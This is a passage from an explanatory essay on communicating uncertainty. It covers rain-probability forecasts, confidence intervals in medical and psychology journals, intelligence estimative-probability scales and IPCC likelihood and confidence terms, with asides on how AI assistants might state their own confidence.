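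Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) found more confusion in a larger survey, *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*. They asked 750 people in five cities whether the phrase in the title meant rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose days, which is the closest to what meteorologists mean. Only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most common answer was 30% of the time, which would mean that rain was certain. A few people thought the phrase meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

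Years of exposure to such forecasts helped only slightly. Amsterdam had had them since 1975, but they rarely included an explanation of what the percentage referred to. The Dutch weather institute's website matched a 30–70% chance with rain "in some places".

Professionals can be confused too. Murphy and Winkler asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for the chance of rain at each of five points and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. The figure for the area should normally be higher than the figure for any point, because rain can miss all five points and still fall elsewhere in the area. But on 685 of 770 occasions the forecasters gave the area the same figure as the point where rain was most likely, and on 59 they gave it a lower one. A Weather Service social scientist who studied how the public interprets forecasts was also unsure what a 20% chance of rain meant when Connecticut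 Public (2014) interviewed her.

### What the number is worth

The Philadelphia record lets us calculate how much money a probability forecast could have saved someone. For example, a contractor might pay $100 to cover fresh concrete, or lose $1,000 if it gets rained on uncovered. Covering it saves money on average whenever the chance of rain is above 10%.

Suppose the contractor is told only "rain" or "no rain", and the forecaster says "rain" when the probability is at least 50%. Over the 1,462 periods in the table, the forecast would have been "rain" 210 times. It rained in 113 of the other 1,252 periods, or 9%, so the contractor's best policy is to leave the concrete uncovered when the forecast is "no rain". Covering it 210 times and losing it 113 times costs $134,000. A contractor who is told the probabilities and covers the concrete at 20% or more covers it about 484 times and loses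 it about 42 times, at a total cost of about $91,000, which is about a third less.

If covering the concrete cost $500, knowing the probability would save the contractor nothing, because the right point to act would be 50%, where the plain forecast changes from "no rain" to "rain". A probability is most useful to people whose costs are very different from those the forecaster had in mind. When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how likely rain had to be before people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand, the average answers were between 51% and 56%, however people had interpreted "30%". For that decision, a plain forecast would serve the average person nearly as well, and misunderstanding what the probability refers to does little harm. The contractor in this example also knows the costs exactly and follows the rule every time, which few real people do.

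### The Weather Channel's extra rain

Viewers who get wet after a dry forecast are likely to be angrier than viewers who carried an umbrella for nothing, so a commercial broadcaster might gain by overstating small chances of rain. This is a popular explanation for the "wet bias" of the Weather Channel, an American television network.

Bickel and Kim found the bias in 169,163 forecasts that they collected from the company's website between November 2004 and January 2006 for 42 American locations. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. But when the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time, and more than a quarter of all same-day forecasts were for 20%. From April to September, same-day forecasts were 8.6 percentage points too high on average.

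Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with one of the company's meteorologists, suggest a more mundane cause. The human forecasters set the probability indirectly, by choosing a description such as "partly cloudy" or "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the numbers to fit. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, and the program seems to have treated all the dry values as nearly equivalent. In a later summary in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim blame the company's "policies and tools". Neither paper tests whether anyone wanted to keep viewers from getting caught in the rain, and the forecasts alone can't settle that question.

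Forecasts for more than six days ahead were mostly unedited computer output. Eight days ahead, the site gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Those forecasts scored 12% worse than always giving the usual frequency of rain as the forecast. The website did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to record them every day. Most viewers had no practical way to discover that rain fell on about one in eighteen of the days given a 20% chance.

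### An assistant without a rain gauge

A chatbot may get questions about tax, a rash and a Canadian television series, one after another. It usually gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if the user comes back to complain or the answer can be tested immediately, as code can. Even then, the model does not normally change between conversations.

Developers can provide some of the scoring and feedback that an AI model lacks in ordinary use. They can train and test it on questions with known answers, score it by a common measure, and give it far more feedback than any forecaster gets in a career. But this practice is less like the model's real task than a forecaster's is, because users often ask a model questions whose answers they can't find, while forecasters practise on the same kind of question that the public relies on them to answer.

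Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) explain in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* why feedback matters even to someone who reasons perfectly. Such a person should always expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next judgement. Without feedback, they should expect this over a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent, meaning that learning one outcome would not change their probabilities for the others.

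An assistant's answers often fail that test. Suppose an assistant gets either 80% or 60% of its answers right in some obscure field, depending on how well it knows the field, and it can't tell which. Then 70% is a sensible confidence for each answer. But over 1,000 answers, the share it gets right will almost certainly be close to 80% or 60%, not 70%. A forecaster who saw the results would notice the gap within a few dozen answers and adjust, but an assistant that never sees them will keep saying 70%.

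Assistants can also repeat the forecasters' mistake of not saying what the percentage refers to. If an assistant writes a paragraph of ten claims and adds "70% sure", a reader could take this to mean that the main conclusion is probably right, that all ten claims are probably right, or that about seven of them are. "KVOS, about 60% sure" avoids this ambiguity because it makes only one claim.

A developer could still produce something like Stallard's table for a subject such as tax by sampling the assistant's answers to real users, having experts check them, and publishing how often the answers given with 70% confidence were right. This would cost much more than reading a rain gauge, and the experts would disagree on some questions.

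## Medicine and psychology: confidence intervals required by editors

In the 1980s a few medical editors began requiring authors to report how uncertain their results were as a condition of publication, and other leading journals soon did the same. Authors included the confidence intervals but mostly ignored them when drawing conclusions.

The editors wanted confidence intervals instead of p-values, or at least alongside them. Suppose a small trial finds that a new drug lowers blood pressure by 6 points more than a placebo does. The researchers could report "p = 0.13". A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug does nothing, and by convention a result is "statistically significant" only if its p-value is below 0.05. This result is not, so many readers will conclude that the drug doesn't work. The researchers could instead report a 95% confidence interval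 of −2 to 14 points. If its assumptions hold, the method used to calculate this interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Readers can then see that the result is compatible with both a useless drug and a very good one, and that the trial was too small to tell which. The interval also shows whether the result is significant, since a 95% interval that includes zero corresponds to a p-value above 0.05.

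### How medical editors brought in intervals

Medicine had adopted significance tests because they looked efficient and objective, according to *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?* (Fidler, 2006). In the 1950s companies began marketing antibiotics and steroids, and reformers wanted a faster way to judge them than the opinions of individual physicians, which were open to bias and commercial pressure. Significance tests appeared in 18% of articles in three leading medical journals in 1950 and in 51% by 1970, and by then some researchers already thought their colleagues relied on them too much.

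One of the critics, the American epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1978 that significance tests were a misleading guide to a study's results and that researchers should estimate effect sizes instead, as Boston University's *Kenneth J Rothman, DrPH* recounts. After becoming an assistant editor of the American Journal of Public Health in 1984, he wrote to authors who were revising their papers and told them to remove "all references to statistical hypothesis testing and statistical significance". At Epidemiology, which he founded in 1990, he advised authors that leaving out significance tests would improve their chances of publication, and added that "we do not publish them at all".

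In Britain, the statisticians Martin Gardner and Douglas Altman argued for confidence intervals in the British Medical Journal in 1986. They said that medical researchers usually want to know how big a difference is, and that sorting results into significant and non-significant doesn't tell them. The British Medical Journal and several other journals changed their policies around this time, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added its support by the end of the decade. Gardner and Altman had also noticed that most statistics textbooks did not explain how to calculate the intervals, and in 1989 they published a book that did, with software.

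Reporting guidelines later made intervals a standard expectation. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021* (Stang and Rothman, 2023) reports that many journals require authors to follow CONSORT, a mid-1990s guideline for randomised trials that calls for a measure of precision, such as a confidence interval, with each estimated effect. *Reporting of Statistical Inference in Abstracts of Major Cancer Journals* notes that the guidelines for observational studies and systematic reviews also call for this. By 2003 about 85% of articles in ten leading medical journals reported intervals.

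### Printed but seldom used

To check what Rothman's rules had achieved, Fidler and four colleagues examined 594 articles published in the American Journal of Public Health between 1982 and 2000, and 110 articles from the 1990 and 2000 volumes of Epidemiology. At the American Journal of Public Health, the share of articles that relied only on p-values fell from 63% to 5%, and the share that reported confidence intervals rose from 10% to 54%. Nearly all of this change happened within two years of Rothman's arrival. Fidler reports that more than 90% of the Epidemiology articles from 2000 had intervals and none had a p-value.

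At the American Journal of Public Health, reliance on p-values alone fell by 58 percentage points, but interval reporting rose by only 44, so some authors seem to have dropped the test without replacing it. More disappointingly, very few authors referred to their intervals in their discussion sections. Fidler and her colleagues called this compliance superficial because authors reported the uncertainty in the required form but did not use it in their reasoning or conclusions. For example, an author could print "−2 to 14" in a table and still write that the drug had no effect.

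Rothman edited Epidemiology until 2001, according to MDWiki's *Kenneth Rothman (epidemiologist)*, and a milder form of his policy remained after he left. Greenland and Poole (2013) quote instructions that "strongly discourage" p-values and the language of significance, whereas Rothman had refused to print them. Stang, Deckert and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical inference in abstracts of major medical and epidemiology journals 1975-2014*, found that the use of confidence intervals had grown more in epidemiology journals than in general medical ones.

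The habit of ignoring intervals did not depend on him either. *Statistical Significance Testing in the American Journal of Epidemiology, 1970-1990* (Savitz, Tolo and Poole, 1994) found that intervals had become ubiquitous in that journal's tables while the text still stressed significance. Editors in conservation biology had pushed less for intervals. *Impact of Criticism of Null-Hypothesis Significance Testing on Statistical Reporting Practices* (Fidler, Burgman and colleagues) found that 26 of 100 articles from 2005 in that field reported them. Only eight of those interpreted the intervals, even though the study counted any use of the word "precision" about an interval as interpretation.

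When authors do interpret an interval, they often only check whether it includes zero, or whichever value means "no effect". In Preventive Veterinary Medicine, 61% of the discussion sections that reported intervals treated at least some of them this way, according to *The reporting of p values, confidence intervals and statistical significance*. In *Confidence Intervals Don’t Change How We Think about Data*, the psychologist Simonsohn (2014) looked at a leading journal's ten most recent papers citing a statistical program popular in his field. For one kind of analysis, the program reports intervals and no p-values. All ten papers used the intervals only to decide whether there was an effect, and none discussed the effect's size or precision. One concluded that there was no effect because its interval included zero, although the interval also included large effects.

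Ten papers is a tiny sample, but Simonsohn's worry is reasonable. Readers who look only at whether an interval excludes zero will treat p-values of 0.049 and 0.0002 alike, and so learn less than they would from the p-values themselves. But even if the author ignores an interval, another researcher can combine it with the results of other studies, which is much harder when a paper reports only that a result was "not significant".

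An AI assistant could comply just as superficially. It might say it is 60% sure a contract clause is enforceable, then advise the user to sign as if the matter were settled. Checking for a percentage would not reveal the problem, and neither would checking calibration, because the 60% could be accurate. Benchmark designers, who have some of an editor's power over AI developers, could instead test whether the advice changes with the stated confidence. An assistant that recommends the same thing at 60% as at 95%, even when a mistake would be expensive, is probably ignoring the figure.

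### Why psychology changed less

Psychologists had criticised significance tests for longer than medical researchers, and at greater length. Fidler had collected more than 700 references on the subject from psychology alone. Yet the tests appeared in about 82% of articles in four leading psychology journals in the mid-1950s, 94% of articles in a wider survey of the late 1990s, and 98% of empirical articles in ten leading journals in 2003.

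In the 1990s Philip Kendall, Geoff Loftus and Bruce Thompson each pressed for better reporting as editor of a psychology journal. Fidler judges that changes of this kind were limited and short-lived and mostly failed to spread to other journals, though she allows that Thompson's changes, which nobody had assessed, may have lasted. The American Psychological Association appointed a task force in 1996, which published guidelines in 1999. The association's 2001 publication manual, which sets standards for more than 1,000 journals, called confidence intervals "in general, the best reporting strategy", but in 2006 Fidler could see little effect.

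Part of the difference was that the manual only recommended intervals, whereas Rothman made authors remove their significance tests before he would publish their papers. Medical researchers also had more practical help. Gardner and Altman's textbook came out within a few years of the new policies, but comparable books for psychologists appeared only in the early 2000s, after decades of criticism. Fidler and Cumming (2007), in *Lessons learned from statistical reform efforts in other disciplines*, conclude that reformers need both journal editors and books, articles and software that show researchers what to do.

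Another reason, according to Simonsohn, is that many psychologists have little use for the information. A doctor needs to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure by 1 point or by 14, but a laboratory psychologist is often testing a theory that predicts only that one group will score higher than another. The size of the effect in the laboratory may be a poor guide to its importance elsewhere, and measuring it with even moderate precision can take more participants than a laboratory can plausibly recruit. Similarly, buyers of noise tests came to want uncertainty figures only once they had to compare results or check them against a limit. If Simonsohn is right, editors who require intervals from researchers who don't need them should expect superficial compliance.

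Psychologists have reported intervals more often since then. The Association for Psychological Science's *Advancing Science Through the Use of “New Statistics”* promoted a tutorial by Geoff Cumming, one of Fidler's co-authors, on reporting effect sizes and intervals. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* (Böschen, 2023) used software to search 57,909 articles from 12 journals. Intervals appeared in 21% of articles up to 2015 and 32% of later ones, reaching 35% in 2021. At one journal the share rose from 19% to 90%, so psychologists will evidently report intervals when a journal's editors are determined enough. The typical share of reported p-values that were significant stayed at 69%.

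The editors of Basic and Applied Social Psychology went furthest, banning p-values and hypothesis tests in 2015. They also banned confidence intervals, so authors could not report those instead. According to Böschen, the psychologist Daniël Lakens found that authors did not turn to Bayesian methods either, and that the quality of the papers tended to fall because they no longer showed how imprecise the measurements were. The ban removed methods that researchers often misused, but it left readers with less information about uncertainty.

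### Whether intervals improve interpretation

Reformers mostly assumed that researchers would understand confidence intervals better than p-values. Fidler, who favours intervals, calls it remarkable that reformers had campaigned for the change, and in some fields achieved it, without evidence for this assumption.

Her own experiments gave a mixed answer. She showed ecology students a result much like the blood pressure example, from a study too small to detect an effect reliably. With a significance test, 24 of 55 students wrongly took the result as evidence of no effect. With an interval, only 10 of 55 did. But when she asked 180 students what an interval is, 22% chose the right description, while others thought, for instance, that it showed the range of individual scores. Only 16% knew that intervals get narrower as samples get larger, and 73% thought that a 90% interval is wider than a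 95% interval from the same data. (It is narrower, because it has to capture the true value less often.)

Experienced researchers do not seem to do much better. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4. Only about 2% of participants recognised that all six were false, and experience made almost no difference.

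One of the six statements was that the true value has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. Under the standard theory this is false, because the 95% describes the method, and a particular interval either contains the true value or doesn't. Some researchers have disputed marking the statement false, and the mistake is less serious than it sounds. Someone who says of many valid 95% intervals that each contains the true value will be right about 95% of the time, which is what calibration requires. The reasoning can fail for a particular interval, for example when earlier studies make every value in it implausible.

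Researchers also tend to think that if they repeated a study many times, about 95% of the new averages would fall inside the original 95% interval. The right figure is about 83%, because each new average has a random error of its own. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation √2 times the standard error of either one, so an interval that extends 1.96 standard errors each way covers only 1.96/√2, or about 1.39, of those standard deviations each way. Researchers who expect 95% will be surprised by ordinary disagreements between studies and may look for other explanations when the cause is chance.

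Two further experiments in the review compare the formats directly. In the first, 330 published researchers compared two studies with similar results, only one of which was statistically significant. Among those who saw intervals, 94.7% of those who interpreted them without mentioning significance correctly said that the studies agreed, compared with 40% of those who mentioned it. Participants chose for themselves whether to mention significance, so those who didn't may simply have understood statistics better. In the second, 66 PhD students made fewer errors with intervals than with tests. However, the experimenters had expected intervals to reduce the sudden drop in confidence as results crossed the 0.05 threshold, and this drop was more common with intervals.

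Lytsy and colleagues conclude that confidence intervals reduce some misreadings, leave many in place and may introduce others. The most consistent benefit is that fewer people mistake "we couldn't tell" for "there is no effect". Similarly, when an AI assistant searches for evidence and finds none, a user may take "I found no evidence of side effects" to mean "there are no side effects".

### The case for keeping significance tests

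Lakens thinks that confidence intervals should accompany hypothesis tests, not replace them. When a group of physiotherapy editors proposed giving up p-values, he replied that several of their complaints applied equally to intervals. They objected, for example, that a p-value does not give the probability that a hypothesis is true, but neither does an interval. The editors also told authors to check whether the whole interval lay above the smallest effect that patients would find worthwhile. Lakens pointed out that this is a hypothesis test with a threshold other than zero. He worried most that without tests, authors would claim effects when they were looking at random noise.

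This risk grows with the number of results in a study. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. There is the same chance that at least one of the 20 outcomes' 95% intervals will miss the true value. The New England Journal of Medicine's 2019 guidelines allow p-values only in analyses that adjust for the number of comparisons. They allow unadjusted intervals, but only with a warning that the inferences "may not be reproducible". In *The NEJM Issues New Guidelines on Statistical Reporting* (2019), the philosopher Deborah Mayo welcomes the restriction on p-values and argues that intervals without the same adjustment cannot replace tests.

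Kafadar (2021), a statistician who defends tests, accepts in the editorial *Statistical Significance, P-Values, and Replicability* that the 0.05 threshold is often arbitrary. *Methods of Reporting Statistical Results from Medical Research Studies* calls it "coercive" for editors to impose a single approach based on guesses about how well future authors will use it. The experiments on interpretation partly support this objection, since the advantage of intervals is real but modest. These arguments count against Rothman's stricter rule, and more heavily against the 2015 ban, but not against asking authors for an interval as well as a test.

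### What journals print now

Stang and Rothman searched the abstracts of 385,867 randomised trials from 1975 to 2021. Among abstracts that reported any statistical inference, the share with a confidence interval rose from 0.5% to 29%. P-values without intervals have been the most common style since 1990, and 77% of such abstracts from 2015 to 2021 still used the language of significance. More than 40 years after Rothman's first article on the subject, medicine was still far from what he had asked for.

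Newer fields have adopted confidence intervals more widely. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of major HIV and AIDS journals* (Stang, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a literature that began in the 1980s, as the new policies were coming in. Among abstracts with any statistical inference, the share with intervals rose from 11% in 1988 to 56% in 2022. At The Lancet HIV, one of the youngest of these journals, it was 89% in the last six years of the survey. Across all the journals in those years, 52% gave an interval, but only 24% gave one with neither a p-value nor a mention of significance, so more than half of the abstracts with intervals still used the older way of reporting as well.

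Abstracts report fewer measures of precision than the full papers do, because CONSORT does not specify whether abstracts must include them. Readers who stop at the abstract will miss an interval that appears only in the results section. Users may likewise read only the first few lines of a long answer from an AI assistant and miss a doubt that appears only at the end.

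## Intelligence and climate reports: fixed scales of probability words

An intelligence analyst judging whether one country will invade another lacks the kind of data that lets a medical researcher calculate a confidence interval. Analysts have therefore mostly expressed their doubts in words. Their agencies, and later the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, have tried to give those words a common meaning by assigning each a range of probabilities.

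### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 article for fellow intelligence officers, that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely.

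Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant by it. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest somewhere in between. This was the office's 29th estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had really agreed on any of the others.

Sherman Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, tried to match words to odds. They first listed 11 phrases and gave each a number, but soon decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them. For their second version, they started from the numbers and used only five steps, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). They reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody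 could estimate. Analysts were never to modify the word, so they could not write "serious possibility".

Kent also noticed that cautious writers combine hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" should mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, though the writer almost always means 75%. When an AI assistant writes "I think it's probably", its user likewise can't tell whether the second hedge lowers the probability.

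Some officers pinned the chart to their walls, and many laughed at it. Kent called his more serious opponents "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. They believed that writing about human affairs could convey only a general idea, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Kent conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. He also had no way to enforce the rules when a superior, such as the head of the CIA, rewrote a sentence. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for persuading colleagues one at a time.

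The people who used the estimates could make it harder for analysts to be honest. Analysts who said that something was impossible to estimate might be asked what they were paid for, or be told that the customer would go to someone who knew less. They usually gave in and supplied an estimate with warnings attached. Once, they overprinted tables of figures in red in case someone separated the tables from the warnings in the text.

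Flat statements remained common. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted 50 different probability words in the main judgements of US intelligence estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. The most common by far was "will", with more than 700 uses.

### From percentages to Directive 203

In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages to express uncertainty in selected reports. Marchio (2014) recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that the agency's leaders thought analysts could use numbers if weather forecasters could. Analysts gave a percentage for the chance that a judgement was right and a letter, A, B or C, for their confidence in the sources.

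The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, which they said gave them more confidence in the agency's judgements, but few liked the letters. The agency kept the percentages and dropped the letters. But readers with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply, and a separate 1977 study, based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, found little demand for numerical scales. The interviewees seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", even though the words did not mean the same thing to everyone.

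The percentages lasted until at least August 1977, and probably about two years longer. Marchio could not find a definite reason why they ended, but thinks it mattered that the senior officials who had pushed for them left. One analyst who had written the reports also blamed poor training and a failure to track which judgements proved accurate. Weather forecasters, from whom the agency had copied the percentages, routinely checked theirs.

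Interest revived after US agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress required regular checks on whether intelligence reports properly expressed their uncertainty. The agencies still resisted using numbers. A 2007 estimate on Iraq, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, explained its probability words in a box but warned that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

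That changed in January 2015 with a new version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for analysts in all US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) divides the range from 1% to 99% into seven steps and gives each step two names, such as "likely" and "probable" for 55–80%. Analysts who mix the two sets of names must tell readers that the paired names mean the same thing. The directive gave American analysts an official version of Kent's chart more than half a century after he gave up. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* page records a further revision and approval in June 2023.

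### The climate panel's two scales

Hundreds of scientists from different disciplines write the IPCC's reports, and in the early ones each group of authors described uncertainty in its own way. A guidance note from 2010 gives them two main scales. The likelihood scale ties words to probabilities, much as Directive 203 does, for findings whose probability the authors can estimate. These are its seven basic terms beside the nearest American ones:

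| Meaning | Kent | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | none | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely or probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | none | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

Intelligence reports and climate reports define "likely" differently, so a reader who moves from one to the other has to learn the word again. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so any finding that is "very likely" is also "likely". If 95% of the panel's "likely" findings turned out to be true, the panel would have followed its guidance, even though many readers would have thought the findings much less certain than they were.

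The second scale expresses confidence in five levels, from very low to very high, without numbers. Authors judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement among the studies is low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but no formula turns the two ratings into a level, so the authors have to choose the level themselves.

The panel's 2013 report on the physical science applies both scales to one finding, that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, with "medium confidence". "Likely" means that the authors judged the probability to be at least 66%, and "medium confidence" describes the support for that judgement. Thermometer records cover only a small part of the 1,400 years, so scientists have to infer earlier temperatures from evidence such as tree rings and ice cores. The 2010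 guidance lets authors omit the confidence level when it is high or very high, so a reader who knows the rules will take "medium" as a warning.

Van der Bles and her colleagues would call the likelihood direct uncertainty about the claim, and the confidence indirect uncertainty about the evidence behind it. Directive 203 makes a similar distinction but bars analysts from stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An American analyst would have to write in one sentence that the period was probably the warmest, and in another that the analyst had moderate confidence in this judgement.

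### Why people confuse likelihood with confidence

In ordinary English, someone who is confident that it will rain thinks rain is likely. The IPCC once used "confidence" in nearly the same way. Its 2007 report defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, and the IPCC kept the numbers until its 2010 guidance.

The distinction is difficult even for people who know the definitions. Suppose the scientists who made the temperature finding first put its probability at 85%, then lowered it to 70% because the tree-ring evidence was thin. A reader who sees "medium confidence" and lowers the probability again will count the same weakness twice. But if the scientists did not allow for the thin evidence in their probability, a reader who ignores the confidence level will not count it at all. Readers cannot tell from the sentence whether the probability already allows for the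 thin evidence.

A paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, makes the same point about American reports. The quality of the sources affects both how likely an event seems and how much confidence the analyst can have in that estimate. The paper, completed in about 2019 and released in 2024, gives the hypothetical example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia, but expresses low confidence in the judgement. This is nonsense, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty. The analyst could reasonably write "probably", with moderate confidence.

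According to the paper, the 2015 rule about separate sentences had not ended the confusion. Agencies used the same three levels of confidence but disagreed about what should determine them. Some considered only the quality of the sources, while others also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most reports seemed to use "moderate". Readers cannot use a confidence level that hardly ever changes to tell strong judgements from weak ones, and the uniform assistant's "70%" had the same problem.

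Climate report authors have similar trouble. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, by Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues, describes a survey of experts who had written for the panel. Physical scientists knew the panel's guidance better than the other experts and followed it more often. The experts also gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it was paired with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". The official scale defines "likely" as 66–100% in both cases, though the experts' reading is sensible.

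*Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) notes that the panel had left its framework unchanged since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. The panel is now preparing its seventh assessment, and IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing that the panel has not endorsed, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. The briefing was written for a workshop that February, which aimed in part to consider how systematic reviews could strengthen the assessment of uncertainty. Expert reviewers were due to have the first draft of the new physical science report from August to October (IPCC, 2026), so its authors have been writing while that discussion continues.

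### Printing the number beside the word

Giving readers a table of definitions doesn't ensure that they use it. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities they thought the authors meant. The volunteers tended to answer too close to 50%, putting "very likely" well below the intended 90% and "very unlikely" well above the intended 10%. Volunteers who had the panel's table of definitions to consult still made this mistake.

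Other volunteers saw the numerical range in the sentence, right after the word. Their answers were closer to the official meanings and varied less from person to person, and they distinguished better between the terms. People's interpretations also depended partly on their views about climate change, but printing the numbers helped regardless of those views.

Budescu and his colleagues repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in 2014. They found the same pull towards 50% and the same improvement from adding the range. This is strong evidence that the problem is not limited to English or to American politics.

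Part of the improvement must come from copying, since someone who has just read "greater than 90%" hardly needs to interpret "very likely". But the scale is meant to tell readers what range the authors intend, and a table at the front of the report had failed to do that. These experiments did not test whether readers then make better decisions.

A number can also correct the impression a word gives of how much a risk matters. Kent worried about how to report a 30% chance of something important, because the word for it on his chart was "improbable", which sounds safe to ignore. The article in Issues in Science and Technology describes how researchers in 2005, when bird flu was spreading, asked two groups of experts how likely the virus was to start passing efficiently between people within three years. Public health experts mostly said about 10%. Technology experts gave higher figures, probably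 because they had noticed how worried the health experts were. A 10% chance was worth worrying about, since the experts expected about 15% of those infected to die, but on the IPCC's scale it would be "very unlikely".

An assistant could easily write "very unlikely (about 10%)". Its developer could also make it use the same vocabulary in every conversation, which Kent could not make the head of the CIA do. But the developer cannot train the users, and most of them will never read a table of definitions, so the answer needs to include the number.

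### Clear words for overconfident judgements

Even if every analyst used "almost certain" for 95–99% and every reader understood it that way, the analysts could still be wrong a third of the time when they used it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found roughly this among people who make or advise on security policy. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, all studying at four defence colleges. Each judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

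Across more than 60,000 judgements, the officials were badly overconfident. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and statements they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Some had to use standard American probability words instead of numbers, and the results were similar. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

Their average Brier score was 0.280. Someone who answered "50%" to every question would have scored 0.250, which is better. The officials did know something, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence worsened their scores more than this knowledge improved them. The Brier formula gives an average penalty of 0.354 for "90%" answers that are right 57% of the time, compared with 0.245 if those answers had been "57%". Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials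 would have scored better by being less certain about every answer.

They were also too ready to believe whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to at most 100%, but across 280 pairs of questions like these they came to 110%. AI developers could run the same check by asking an assistant in separate conversations how likely a claim is to be true and how likely it is to be false.

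Before starting the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have done better with less certainty. These officials scored 0.274 on average, which was better than the 0.291 for the 643 who did not get this information. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving answers closer to 50%. They still did worse than someone who always said 50%, and Friedman could not test whether the effect lasted because each official took only one survey.

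These were also quick answers to a questionnaire, without research or discussion with colleagues, so finished intelligence reports may be much better calibrated. The questions may have been unusually tricky too, since 775 members of the public did about as badly on one of the same surveys. Friedman cites studies of real intelligence work, which had mixed results. The largest covered 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts of the Middle East, who were underconfident. Another, of 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons, found overconfidence at first, followed by improvement.

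Nobody knows how well calibrated American analysts are in general, because their agencies have traditionally resisted collecting the data. In a footnote to an earlier version of the paper, Friedman reports that the agencies feared exposing analysts to excessive criticism. Every group he surveyed said that feedback on their calibration was new to them. Directive 203 requires agencies to review their reports against its standards, but a reviewer can confirm that an analyst used "likely" in the approved way without checking whether the event occurred.

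A fixed vocabulary at least makes it possible to check forecasts against outcomes. Nobody could have scored "serious possibility", because the people who wrote it had meant anything from 20% to 80%. If "likely" is defined as 55–80%, then out of a few hundred judgements marked "likely", 55–80% should come true. The events need definitions as well. "Instability will probably increase" uses an approved probability word, but two reviewers could still disagree about whether it came true.

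Once someone has checked analysts' estimates against outcomes, readers can correct for a bias even if the analysts never do. Friedman advises officials to treat what they think is likely as closer to 60% than to 90%. A developer who found that an assistant's "very likely" answers were right only 70% of the time could similarly have the assistant call them "likely" until its judgement improved.

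## Economic forecasts and official figures: where single numbers persisted

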